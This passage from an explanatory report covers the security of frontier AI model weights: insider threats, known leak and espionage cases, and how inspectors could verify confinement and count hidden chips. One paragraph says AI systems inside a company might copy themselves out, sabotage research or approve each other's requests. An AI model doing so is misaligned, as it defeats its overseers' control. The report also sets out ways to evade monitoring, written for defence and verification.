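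Scher and Thiergart also describe a cruder limit that needs no secure chips. Operators could wire chips into small groups with only slow connections between groups, and inspectors could check the wiring with cameras. A model too big for one group would run very slowly. Groups of four would be too small for a trillion-weight model on H100s but not on the newest chips, so the permitted group size would have to shrink with each new generation.

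### How they compare with confinement

| Alternative | Does it still need guarded buildings? | What if the model can run on consumer hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption for listed chips | Yes, around the listed chips, unless they can resist their owner | It works while the weights stay encrypted, but a decrypted copy runs anywhere |
| One piece in a monitored centre | Yes, around the centre | It works until someone copies or replaces the piece |
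| Restrictions on nearly all AI chips | Fewer, if the enclosures hold | It fails |

None of these could replace confinement today. Encrypting the weights for listed chips would add the most to confinement, because each makes up for a weakness in the other. A guarded building limits who can touch the machines, a protection the chip makers leave out. An outgoing data limit can't stop someone from stealing a drive, but encryption makes the file on it useless. RAND's scale already combines the two at SL4. Secure enclosures would also be easier to introduce at the declared sites, which may have a few hundred thousand chips to fit, than on nearly every AI chip in the world.

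Restrictions on other chips would be a weaker but useful backup, because they would make an escaped copy harder to run at large scale. Splitting the model would add little where the weights are already confined. It might let a company rent chips in buildings it doesn't trust, but the company would have to accept the risk that somebody there rebuilds the missing piece.

Encryption keys are easy to smuggle out, which matters especially to anyone counting copies. A typical key is 256 bits (32 bytes), short enough for an employee to write on a slip of paper. No limit on outgoing data can stop something that small, so the limit still has to protect the encrypted file. If a developer let encrypted copies spread to backup sites and laptops, one leaked key would make them all usable.

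## How do insiders defeat confinement?

Every control on the weights depends on people to install it, switch it off for maintenance and decide how to respond to its alarms. Encryption and limits on outgoing data therefore work only if the people who hold the keys and set the limits are honest. The harm an insider can do depends on what they can reach, so a company that has guarded against its researchers may still be vulnerable to the technician who replaces its disks.

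### Who can reach what

Researchers who work directly with the weights are the obvious worry. Someone who studies a model's internals has to read the weights, and someone who fine-tunes the model produces new ones. Access control can't do much about them because their work requires access, and copying a checkpoint to steal it can look like copying it to start an experiment. They also make most of the new copies, so a careless researcher can make an inspector's count wrong.

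Administrators may never open a weight file, but they manage accounts, logs and encryption keys, which makes the company's record of who did what less reliable. The replay check, for example, needs a log that nobody can alter, but an administrator may be able to alter it. An administrator could also give an accomplice access for an hour, revoke it and delete the log entry.

A data-centre technician can do little from a keyboard but has physical access to the machines. A limit on network traffic doesn't stop a technician from carrying out a drive in a toolbox. Physical access also weakens confidential computing, because the chip makers don't promise to stop a skilled person who has it. Technicians have a routine excuse for taking hardware out of the building, because drives often fail. If a site has 20,000 drives and 2 per cent fail each year, technicians remove more than one a day. Shredding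 failed drives on site closes this route if somebody supervises the shredding.

Contractors weaken vetting because another company chose them. A developer can screen its own employees for months and still depend on an electrical firm's judgement about whom to send. Outside testers and business partners who receive a copy of a model pose the same problem, since the developer doesn't hire, pay or supervise their staff.

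When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, some of the most powerful insiders work for that company. An executive there may have no login to any machine that holds the weights, but can decide who gets one, reorganise the team that guards the machines, or tell a technician that somebody has approved an unusual job. Companies often split a sensitive task between two people so that each checks the other, but this protects much less if both report to the same executive. The executive may also have a commercial motive, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI models.

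A state can bribe or threaten any of these people into stealing, or get its own agent hired. Vetting is weak against both methods. An agent prepared for the job will have a clean record, and an employee who honestly passes a background check may be coerced days later, when a brother is arrested abroad.

AI systems that work inside the company are insiders too. They might try to copy themselves out or sabotage research, according to *Threat Model*, the part of the SL5 standard that describes attackers. Some of the usual measures against insiders don't work on them. A company can't check a model's debts or deter it with prison, and if two copies of the same model approve each other's requests, the second approval adds little security. The problem will grow as developers hand more of their research to AI. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

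### Weights that leaked through authorised recipients

The best-known leaks of weights are several years old, and both involved models that the developer had already shared with outsiders. In 2023, Meta was gradually releasing its first LLaMA model to researchers and partners when the weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, a week after the announcement. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, of Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, compare this with the January 2024 leak of a model from the French developer Mistral. Mistral had reportedly shared the full model, which had 70 billion weights, with a few other companies, and an employee at one of them leaked it.

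The leaked files were on public websites, so nobody needed a detection system to discover either leak. Mistral's chief executive responded by suggesting that the page hosting the leaked model add an attribution. Neither company could recall the copies. A different watermark in each recipient's file might have identified the source, but only after the leak. Volkov and colleagues also mention, without endorsing it, speculation that one of the leaks was intentional and let the developer avoid responsibility for a release. An inspector would find that hard to rule out.

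### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took documents rather than weights. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer. Prosecutors brought the first charges in March 2024, nearly two years after the first upload.

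At 3 kilobytes a page, 2,000 pages of text come to 6 megabytes. Diagrams would add to that, but a terabyte of weights is more than 100,000 times as large as the text alone. A limit designed to stop weights would not have stopped Ding's uploads. That Ding could upload documents for eleven months also doesn't prove that anyone could have uploaded a frontier model the same way.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't prove that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google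 Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Ding was sentenced to a day short of a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). The US State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, and Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

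A year in prison is unlikely to deter someone who can sell a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. A judge might punish the theft of frontier weights much more severely, but no such case has come to court.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company determined that the device had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, but no court has decided whether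 the charge is true.

The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. Footage from elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room half a dozen times in September without authority to use it, according to the complaint described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI then installed a camera, which the FBI says filmed Alfozan entering and checking behind the television. Alfozan had also used a workplace software tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. OpenAI says its own AI models helped trace the device, and that it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data.

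The alleged link to a foreign state is in dispute. Judge Alex Tse first ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk, and prosecutors pointed to frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). On 24 November, Tse allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond because there was insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of stolen trade secrets or of work as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume the investigation was complete (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026).

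The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, with a hearing due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). Their motion describes dozens of recordings, at least one involving representatives of a foreign government, and AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content. Prosecutors think many of the discussions may contain trade secrets. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) also reports WhatsApp messages with the royal family member about AI projects in Saudi Arabia. Such messages could come from a spy or from an engineer considering a job at home.

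If the account of dozens of recordings is right, the recording probably began more than two days before the discovery. OpenAI would then have caught one device quickly but missed the earlier recordings for some time.

States have recruited technology workers before. The Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* describes allegations that employees passed private information about Twitter users to Saudi Arabia. A jury later convicted one of them, Ahmad Abouammo, who had taken bribes. Abouammo was a US citizen who managed media partnerships, according to SAN's *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*, so a company that looked only for foreign engineers would have missed him. The case is better evidence about how states recruit than about how anyone might steal weights, because a copy of the stolen user data could be small enough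 to send in an ordinary message.

### What known cases can reveal about unknown ones

These cases show that some insiders steal and that states sometimes pay them, but not how often this happens, because unnoticed thefts leave no cases to study. The leaks of weights came to light because somebody published the files, but a spy agency that wanted to use a model would have strong reason to keep its copy secret.

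There is no well-documented public case of an insider secretly taking a frontier model's weights for a state, but several such thefts could have happened without any becoming public. If each theft had a one-in-ten chance of eventually becoming public, there would be a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) that the public had heard of none after ten thefts. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but it is in line with what RAND's experts said about how rarely big state attacks become public.

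Ding's case suggests that even a clumsy insider can go on copying for months. A competent one might last much longer, but the case is only a partial guide to the theft of weights. Documents pass through every office computer, whereas weights are large, few people need to read them, and some companies now monitor and limit the traffic that could carry them out. Google's controls in 2022 may also differ from a frontier developer's in 2026. The known cases therefore don't support a confident estimate of the risk from insiders, and an inspector can't tell from a clean record alone whether a copy has left.

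### The dispute over Anthropic's promise

Who counts as an insider became a practical question in 2025, when Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers its security standard had to stop. The revised policy applied this label to anyone with standing access to "systems that process model weights", and to anyone who could ask for temporary access to them. Claude runs on machines owned by Amazon, Google and other suppliers, so critics asked whether the label covered those companies' staff.

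The critics think either answer is bad for Anthropic. If data-centre managers and executives at the cloud companies are sophisticated insiders, the standard leaves out people who work for Anthropic's competitors. If they aren't, Anthropic has promised to protect the weights against them, and the critics doubt that it can. In their scenario, a senior executive at a cloud company has someone manipulate an inference server to extract an unencrypted copy of Claude's weights. One critic guessed that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, had both the opportunity and a motive.

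An Anthropic employee replied that the exclusion was meant for people with authorised access to the weights themselves. On that reading, the standard must still stop someone at a cloud company who can reach the machines but isn't authorised to access the weights. The employee thought Anthropic probably met that standard, but did not know all the details of how it had checked its partners' controls. The employee added that leaving an attacker outside the standard doesn't mean the company would treat a theft as unimportant.

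Others defended the cloud companies. Amazon says its Nitro system gives no employee a way to access customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. Defenders add that cloud companies already handle top-secret work for the US government, and that someone standing next to a server can't necessarily read its memory. The critics answer that Claude runs mostly in ordinary data centres, not the top-secret ones, and that people with unlimited physical access to computers have a long history of breaking into them.

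The critics have the better case on the policy's wording. It referred to access to systems that process weights, which is much broader than authorised access to weights, and even the employee who defended the policy couldn't explain the choice of words. The security question is harder, because the Nitro design protects well against a curious administrator at a keyboard but gives less assurance against a team with laboratory equipment, plenty of time and a boss who has told the guards to let them in. The 2025 attacks on Intel and AMD processors make the critics' scenario more plausible, but those attacks were done in a laboratory, and nobody has shown publicly that they would yield Claude's weights from a working server.

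The exclusion itself is also defensible. If Anthropic couldn't yet stop a determined employee with access to the weights, admitting it was more useful than promising otherwise. But when a company changes its standard to fit its defences, outsiders have less reason to rely on the next standard.

The current policy, in force since July 2026, only recommends SL4 to the industry as a whole. SL4 includes RAND's SL3 protections against insiders, so the recommendation plausibly covers a cloud company's executives. But an inspector who wanted assurance about those executives would find no commitment by Anthropic to have protections against them in place by a given date.

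### Fewer people, and two of them at a time

The simplest countermeasure is to give fewer people access. Suppose each person with access has an independent one in a thousand chance, in a given year, of being willing or forced to steal the weights. Nobody knows the real figure, but under these assumptions each additional person raises the chance that at least one insider will be willing or forced to steal them.

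| People with access | Chance that at least one would steal | Chance that at least two would |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 3% | 0.04% |

Cutting the access list from 1,000 people to 30 reduces the risk of theft by a single insider about twentyfold. It also hampers research, because people without access have to ask others to run their experiments or work through restricted software. A short list also makes each person on it more valuable to a recruiter, so the one-in-a-thousand chance that any given person is a thief might rise.

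Formal limits on access work only if something enforces them. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who saw the OpenAI arrest as a reason for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. But Alfozan allegedly had no authority to use the conference room, so a lock or a camera would have done more than another rule about who was allowed in.

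Under two-person approval, no single person can carry out a sensitive operation on the weights. In the table, the rule cuts the risk from 3 per cent to 0.04 per cent for a list of 30 people. It helps far less with 1,000 people, where the chance that two of them would steal is 26 per cent. That is much higher than the 3 per cent for a list of 30 with no approval rule, so a company shouldn't treat the rule as a substitute for a short list.

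The company can make collusion harder by choosing the second person at random. If two people out of 1,000 are dishonest, one of them has about one chance in a thousand of drawing the other, and each failed attempt shows a suspicious request to somebody honest. This works only if the second person reads the requests. An engineer who approves fifty a day will soon approve them by habit, and a thief could then hide a bad request among the routine ones without an accomplice. Careful review takes time from two skilled people, and both will be under pressure to skip it during an outage at three in the morning.

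### Hardware that never releases the weights

A company could rely less on trusting people by keeping the weights inside devices that have no command for exporting them. The weights would enter in encrypted form, and only the device could decrypt them. A researcher would send in a permitted instruction, such as to answer a prompt or continue training on a set of documents, and would receive only the result, never the weights.

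Confinement moves trust to the people who design the device, sign its software and load the weights into it. Anyone who can sign an update can add a command that exports the weights, so the signing key may become the most attractive thing in the company to steal. A technician with the right equipment might also attack the device physically. The developer also needs a backup of the weights, which must be kept in another device with the same protection or it becomes the easier target.

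Confinement would most hinder researchers who study a model's internals. The largest Llama 3.1 model represents each token as about 33 kilobytes of numbers at each of its 126 layers, or roughly 4 megabytes in total. Saving all these numbers for 250,000 tokens, about two novels' worth, would produce a terabyte of data. A device that let out this much data could let out the weights too. The analysis would therefore have to run inside the device, with only short summaries leaving, and someone would have to approve the code for every new kind of experiment.

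### Vetting

Vetting is meant to keep untrustworthy people from getting access at all. It can find a false employment history, serious debts or an undisclosed second job, such as a position at a foreign competitor. A later check could reasonably have been expected to catch Ding's second career, which began about three years after Ding joined Google. Repeated screening is therefore more useful than a single check at hiring.

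Spies are rare, so screening flags mostly honest people. If a developer has 2,000 employees, two of them spies, and its screening catches 80 per cent of spies but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest people, it will flag one or two spies and about 100 honest employees. The company won't know which are which. Moving them all to other work would take about 100 honest people off their jobs, but the spies might talk their way through a second interview. Screening by nationality would be even cruder. It would shut out many honest engineers and would have missed Abouammo.

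Private companies also can't search intelligence files. Government help would improve the screening but make a foreign inspector more suspicious, because the agency that helps could use the screening to place its own people near the weights.

### Secure rooms and locked-down laptops

Volkov and colleagues suggest that people who need full access to a model work in a secure room, a practice borrowed from intelligence and aerospace work. The room would be much like the protected areas in the SL5 standard. Guards would take people's phones and other belongings at the door, and staff would regularly search the room for hidden devices. Inside, people could work with the weights freely. This would particularly suit outside auditors, because a thorough audit often requires more than sending a model questions, and giving auditors their own copy risks repeating what happened to Mistral.

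The rooms are a mature technology, but they slow work down. Volkov and colleagues ask whether productivity would fall by 20 per cent, by half or to a tenth, and leave the answer to later research. They believe the rooms could easily be cost-effective in AI hubs and universities, where many people could share them. That seems likely for a few auditors who visit for two weeks. But if several hundred researchers had to work there every day, whether they lost 20 or 90 per cent of their productivity would decide whether the company adopted the rooms at all.

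They also propose a milder version, a locked-down laptop with no USB port or video output that can only connect to the company's research system. The user has only a screen and a keyboard, which carry far less data than a cable. If each screen showed 2,500 bytes of the weights as digits and letters, someone photographing one screen per second would need almost 13 years to copy a terabyte. A camera filming denser patterns could work much faster, so the laptop should also restrict what software can display, and the most sensitive work should still be done in a room without phones.

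Secure rooms do little to stop the technicians and administrators who run the machines, unless the data centre has the same searches as the office.

### Monitoring

Cameras and logs can expose an insider whom the other measures have missed. In the OpenAI investigation, old footage and records of meeting-room searches seemed to form a pattern, but only after staff found the recorder. Before that, nobody had much reason to look, because employees who check a meeting room's capacity are usually trying to book one.

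Software can watch for rarer events, such as a researcher reading an entire weight file at night or an administrator granting and withdrawing a permission within minutes. A company should expect many false alarms, because researchers often make unusual requests. AI may make it practical to search far more of the records than a security team could read. It also creates another insider risk, because anyone who controls the monitoring model or the records it reads can hide their activity from it.

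Separating the monitors from the people they watch helps. Administrators can send logs to a system they can't edit, and a different team, preferably with a different manager, can review the logs. Monitoring costs money and erodes trust. Employees who know that software reads everything they do may leave, and a frontier developer can't easily replace them.

### Collusion

All these measures raise the number of people a thief needs, but enough people working together can defeat any of them. At a well-run site, stealing a drive might require help from the two people allowed near the machines, the guard who searches bags and whoever reviews the footage. A state with the $1 billion budget that the SL5 standard assumes could offer these four people $10 million each, which would total only 4 per cent of that budget.

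Recruiting four insiders is much riskier than paying them. If each person approached has an even chance of reporting the offer, the chance of recruiting all four without a report is one in sixteen, and a single report could expose the operation. This is a strong reason to require several people even though they might collude. The protection is weaker if the four are friends, come from the same small contractor or all fear the same government, because a recruiter who wins over one may get the others with little extra risk. A company should therefore choose people who don't depend on one another, and rotate them so that a recruiter can't know in advance who will be on duty together.

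An insider who has been threatened may be less willing to report the approach than one who has merely turned down money. Giving staff a confidential way to ask for help, with protection for their relatives where possible, may prevent more thefts than adding another camera. None of this helps much if the company's own leaders order the copy, because staff may then regard making it as part of their job.

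## What if the insider is the owner of the model?

Companies design their defences against insiders assuming that the owner wants the weights to stay where they are. An inspector checking an agreement between rival states cannot assume this. Scher and Thiergart expect well-resourced states to try to defeat verification, so the host itself is the suspect. The host pays the guards, issues the badges, holds the encryption keys and keeps the logs.

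Such a host can take a copy of the model without breaking in. A manager asks for a backup on an encrypted drive. Two authorised people approve the request, a guard checks the paperwork, and a van takes the drive to a building that isn't on the list of declared sites. Nobody involved has broken a company rule, and most of them may think the backup is a precaution against fire.

The host may keep a copy without planning to misuse it. It could worry that the other side has kept a spare, or that a missile strike will destroy its declared sites, and a spare of its own costs no more than a portable drive. A company could also keep a copy without telling its own government, which would then vouch in good faith for a false declaration. Baker and colleagues list telling a company's violation from a government's among the broader challenges for verification.

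### Which defences still work against the owner

Vetting doesn't stop a host from copying the weights, because an employee who copies them on the host's orders is loyal to the host. Two-person approval fails too, because both people work for the host. Signed software, encryption and logs don't restrain a host that has the signing and decryption keys and can edit its own records.

Physical features are more reliable, because an inspector can examine them without relying on anyone's honesty. An unbroken shell of walls, floor and ceiling blocks a secret cable whether the owner or a spy tries to run it. If the weights sit in a building with one entrance and a few network links, the inspector has few exits to watch. The size of the weights also helps, because a terabyte takes just as long to pass through a slow link when the owner sends it as when a hacker does. But the host can drill through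 a wall or replace the device that limits the link's speed, so these features help an inspector only while someone outside the host's control keeps checking them.

A few of the measures that can raise a site to SL5 on RAND's scale also make it harder for a foreign inspector to check. Shielding that keeps a building's radio signals from foreign spies also keeps them from the inspector's own intelligence agency. Strict limits on who knows what leave fewer people who could report a violation. Baker and colleagues treat a large workforce as a safeguard because big groups find it hard to keep a secret. They count 287 named contributors to GPT-4. But they warn that a violator could confine the forbidden work to a small, well-vetted and closely watched group, perhaps giving security as the reason. Copying a finished model might take only three or four people.

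### Why nuclear accounting doesn't carry over

For decades, nuclear inspectors have dealt with owners they can't trust. To work out what an AI inspector has to check, Baker and colleagues started from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants. One of the agency's main tools is a mass balance. Inspectors start with the amount of material a plant had at first, add what arrived, subtract what officially left, and compare the result with what is there now. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

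Suppose one host secretly removes 8 kilograms from a plutonium store, and another secretly takes a copy of a model out of a data centre. The inspectors' ledgers might look like this:

| | Plutonium store | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 kg | 3 stored copies |
| Recorded arrivals | 40 kg | 1 copy |
| Recorded departures or deletions | 30 kg | 1 copy |
| Expected now | 510 kg | 3 copies |
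| Found now | 502 kg | 3 copies |
| Missing | 8 kg | Nothing |

The first host has to explain where 8 kilograms went, but the second has no loss to explain because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. If the inspector compared the three remaining files with the declared model bit by bit, all three would match.

Mass balances are also limited by measurement error. An error of 1 per cent on 510 kilograms is about 5 kilograms, and in a plant that handles several tonnes a year, a bomb's worth of plutonium could go missing within the error. Nuclear inspectors therefore back up the weighing with seals on containers and cameras in storage rooms. An inspector of model weights would have only the seals and cameras to rely on.

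Occasional visits are therefore of little use for tracking model weights. An inspector who weighs plutonium in January and again in June can tell whether any left in between, but counting copies of a model on the same dates doesn't show whether one left in February. To know where every copy is in June, the inspector must have known where every copy was at some earlier time and watched every exit continuously since then.

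A break in monitoring would be very hard to repair. If the cameras at a plutonium store fail overnight, inspectors can weigh the material in the morning. But a fast drive writing 5 gigabytes a second can copy a 1-terabyte model in 200 seconds, so a camera failure of a few minutes could mean losing track of that model for good. The parties would have to agree in advance on what happens after such a failure. Power cuts are usually accidental, but a host could also cause one deliberately.

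### Finding a moment to start from

An agreement signed tomorrow would cover models that developers have been copying for months. Even an honest host may not know where all the copies are. A host's first-day declaration to the inspector will list only the copies it knows about and is willing to disclose.

The host could offer to delete every copy outside the declared sites. An inspector can confirm that a particular drive no longer holds the weights by shredding it, or by filling it with random data and reading all of it back. But no examination of the drive can show whether somebody had already copied the weights, because the only evidence would be the other copy, in a place the host hasn't mentioned.

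Arms control faces a milder version of this problem. Inspectors can watch a government destroy a missile, but the government may have hidden others. Building those missiles required a factory, workers, parts and deliveries, which may have left a trail, whereas copying a model takes only one drive and a few minutes.

Deletion is still worth demanding, even though it doesn't give the inspector a trustworthy starting point. It removes copies that thieves could steal, and once the host has declared that no other copies exist, an employee who knows of one can be sure it is a violation.

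The alternative is to cover only models trained under watch from the first step. Training usually starts from random numbers, which are worthless. If inspectors are already watching the exits of the data centre when the run begins, there is no model to copy yet, and every checkpoint is created inside the area they are watching. Plan A, a scenario for an agreement between the United States and China by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, relies on a similar arrangement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the plan, companies would train and host new models in data centres that both countries audit. The network links would be so slow that sending the weights out would take decades, and guards would search people for drives.

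This works only if the training starts from scratch. A developer, or anyone with a secret copy of an old model, can produce a new one with much less computation by training the old one further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations. It would set a lower limit of 10^23 operations for further training of models that existed before the agreement, according to the comparison of eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, 16 hidden H100s would reach that lower limit in about six months. A host with an old copy and a small secret cluster could therefore keep improving the model.

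Leaving out older models matters less if the agreement lets AI progress continue at a controlled pace, as Plan A does, because the hidden copies fall further behind the monitored models every year. It matters more if the agreement stops progress, because the old models then remain the best in the world. Scher and colleagues propose such a halt, but they would let people keep using current AI, so they don't need to know where every copy is. Confinement would be least workable under an agreement that both stopped progress and restricted the use of existing models, because every model it restricted would date from before monitoring began.

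### Counting chips instead

The host still needs chips to run its copy, and it can't copy chips the way it copies files. A chip moved to a secret site is missing from where it should be, so a ledger of chips can reveal a theft, just as a ledger of plutonium can. Harack and colleagues consider computing hardware easier to control than data or algorithms because it is physical. It also comes from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that three companies make the fast memory AI chips need, and that a single company, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors.

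One alleged shortfall shows what such a ledger can reveal. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, while NVIDIA catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and there may be an innocent explanation, but the discrepancy gave investigators a reason to ask. If Megaspeed had instead made 50,000 extra copies of a file, there would have been no comparable discrepancy to investigate.

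Baker and colleagues split the search for undeclared computing into two checks. In the first, the inspector checks that the host has declared all the work its known clusters did, by comparing the declared work with what the chips could have done. If the chips were also doing something else, the declared jobs will seem to have taken too long or used too much power. In the second, the inspector checks that there are no large hidden clusters, either in a concealed part of a known data centre or in a separate building. Both checks have to work, because a host that wants to cheat will choose whichever is easier to evade.

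If both succeed, the number of secret copies the host has made matters much less, because a stored copy can't answer questions until it is run. This is the best answer to the problem of the dishonest owner, and it is a strong one for training, because the 29,000 H100s in the earlier training example would be difficult to hide.

The trillion-weight model in the earlier examples runs on 16 chips, about 1/1,800 as many. Scher and Thiergart give similar figures, with dozens to a few hundred chips for running a model and thousands for a large training run. Baker and colleagues, who limited their survey to large-scale use, concede that it isn't clear whether a frontier model has to run at that scale to be dangerous.

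### How much a host could hide

The table below measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one H100 chip. Its figures are based on a cautious guess that a running copy on 16 of these chips writes 1,000 tokens a second in total. That is enough for 20 AI agents working at the same time, each writing 50 tokens a second.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Running copies | AI agents working at once | Time to train a new model with 10^26 operations |
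|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 20 | 500 years |
| 100 | 6 | 120 | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 62 | 1,240 | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 625 | 12,500 | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 6,250 | 125,000 | 1 month |

A host could hide small amounts of computing inside a declared site. If the inspector can account for the work of 100,000 chips to within 1 per cent, the host can use 1,000 of them to run 62 copies without the inspector knowing. Detecting a single copy would require accounting accurate to 0.016 per cent. Baker and colleagues doubt that power meters and similar sensors could catch such small uses, which would fall within the margin of error. These copies would still be inside the watched building, so their answers would have to leave through exits that the inspector can see.

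A separate hidden site has no such restriction. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which draw about 10 megawatts and need large, conspicuous cooling equipment. They rely on a single public study, in which software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and can be cooled by air-conditioning like that on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

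Those figures apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that even 100,000 could run on the seabed, but only under demanding conditions. Repairs would be much easier in a disused mine. Intelligence agencies may be able to find more than public research suggests, and a large project gives them more people to recruit as informants.

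The number of chips already missing from public records sets a looser limit. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to identify most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of those chips may now be in ordinary data centres that China would declare, but an inspector who started from official sales records would still start with a badly wrong count.

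Plan A's forecasters are more hopeful. They estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But their forecast concerns a programme that uses its hidden chips to train its own AI. Even a share that looks negligible for training could run many copies of a finished model. If China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI's figures imply, 1.5 per cent would be 30,000, enough to run almost 1,900 copies on the first day.

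### Looking for a single copy

Electricity use offers another check, because the power that leaves a substation has to match what its customers use, apart from small losses. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether this could expose a site with only 16 H100s. Including cooling, such a site draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, so it would be hard to pass off as a household. It would also be hard to pass off as an ordinary business if the chips ran day and night, because in a sample of 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a similarly steady demand.

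The host could instead put the chips behind the meter of a factory or hospital that uses at least five times as much power as they do. Inspectors would then have to visit possible hiding places. Parshall finds that many scenarios would need about 30,000 visits a year. This would be a large programme but not an absurd one, since the American workplace safety agency makes roughly as many visits.

But Parshall is looking for secret training networks made up of many small sites, and needs to find only one site. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings where such a site could be hidden. If 1,000 of them hold secret sites, about 300 random visits give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A single running copy needs only one site, and a 95 per cent chance of finding it takes 95,000 visits.

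A secret copy also doesn't have to run all night. Parshall points out that someone who trains a model for only half the day gets half as much done or needs twice as many chips. A host that wants a few answers from a secret copy can easily accept that limit, and can run the chips from nine to five, on the same schedule as the other equipment in an office building.

Canadian utilities have shown that this kind of search can work. At the peak, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at some 4,000 sites, each drawing about as much as 16 H100s by Parshall's estimate. The utility BC Hydro compared readings along its lines and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. That would be an excellent result against a training network, but any one site would still have a good chance of being missed. BC Hydro also wanted to find the thieves, because they were stealing from it. If the host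 is a government, it may control the electricity company, and the inspector would then depend on the government under inspection for the meter readings.

Even the strictest draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, exempts clusters of about this size. It would require monitoring of every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) announced a second limit, of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, to make it harder to train a model secretly across many small sites. MIRI calculates that this limit would nearly double the cost of such a network and require five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and some of them would probably reveal the operation.

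A 1-terabyte model fits under the new limit with 280 gigabytes to spare, so its owner could run a secret copy on hardware that nobody had to register. Lowering the limit to 500 gigabytes would rule out even a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight, but the rule would then also cover every standard server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of memory. Universities and ordinary businesses would have to register machines that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

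Counting chips can therefore limit what a dishonest owner does with a hidden copy, but can't stop the owner from using one. The limit is probably a few hundred running copies if the host disguises its sites poorly, and may be several thousand if it disguises them well. Even the higher limit would hamper a state that wanted to automate its AI research in secret, because the experiments would compete with the agents for the same hidden chips. But a limit on copies would do little to prevent a forbidden job that needs only one copy for a week.

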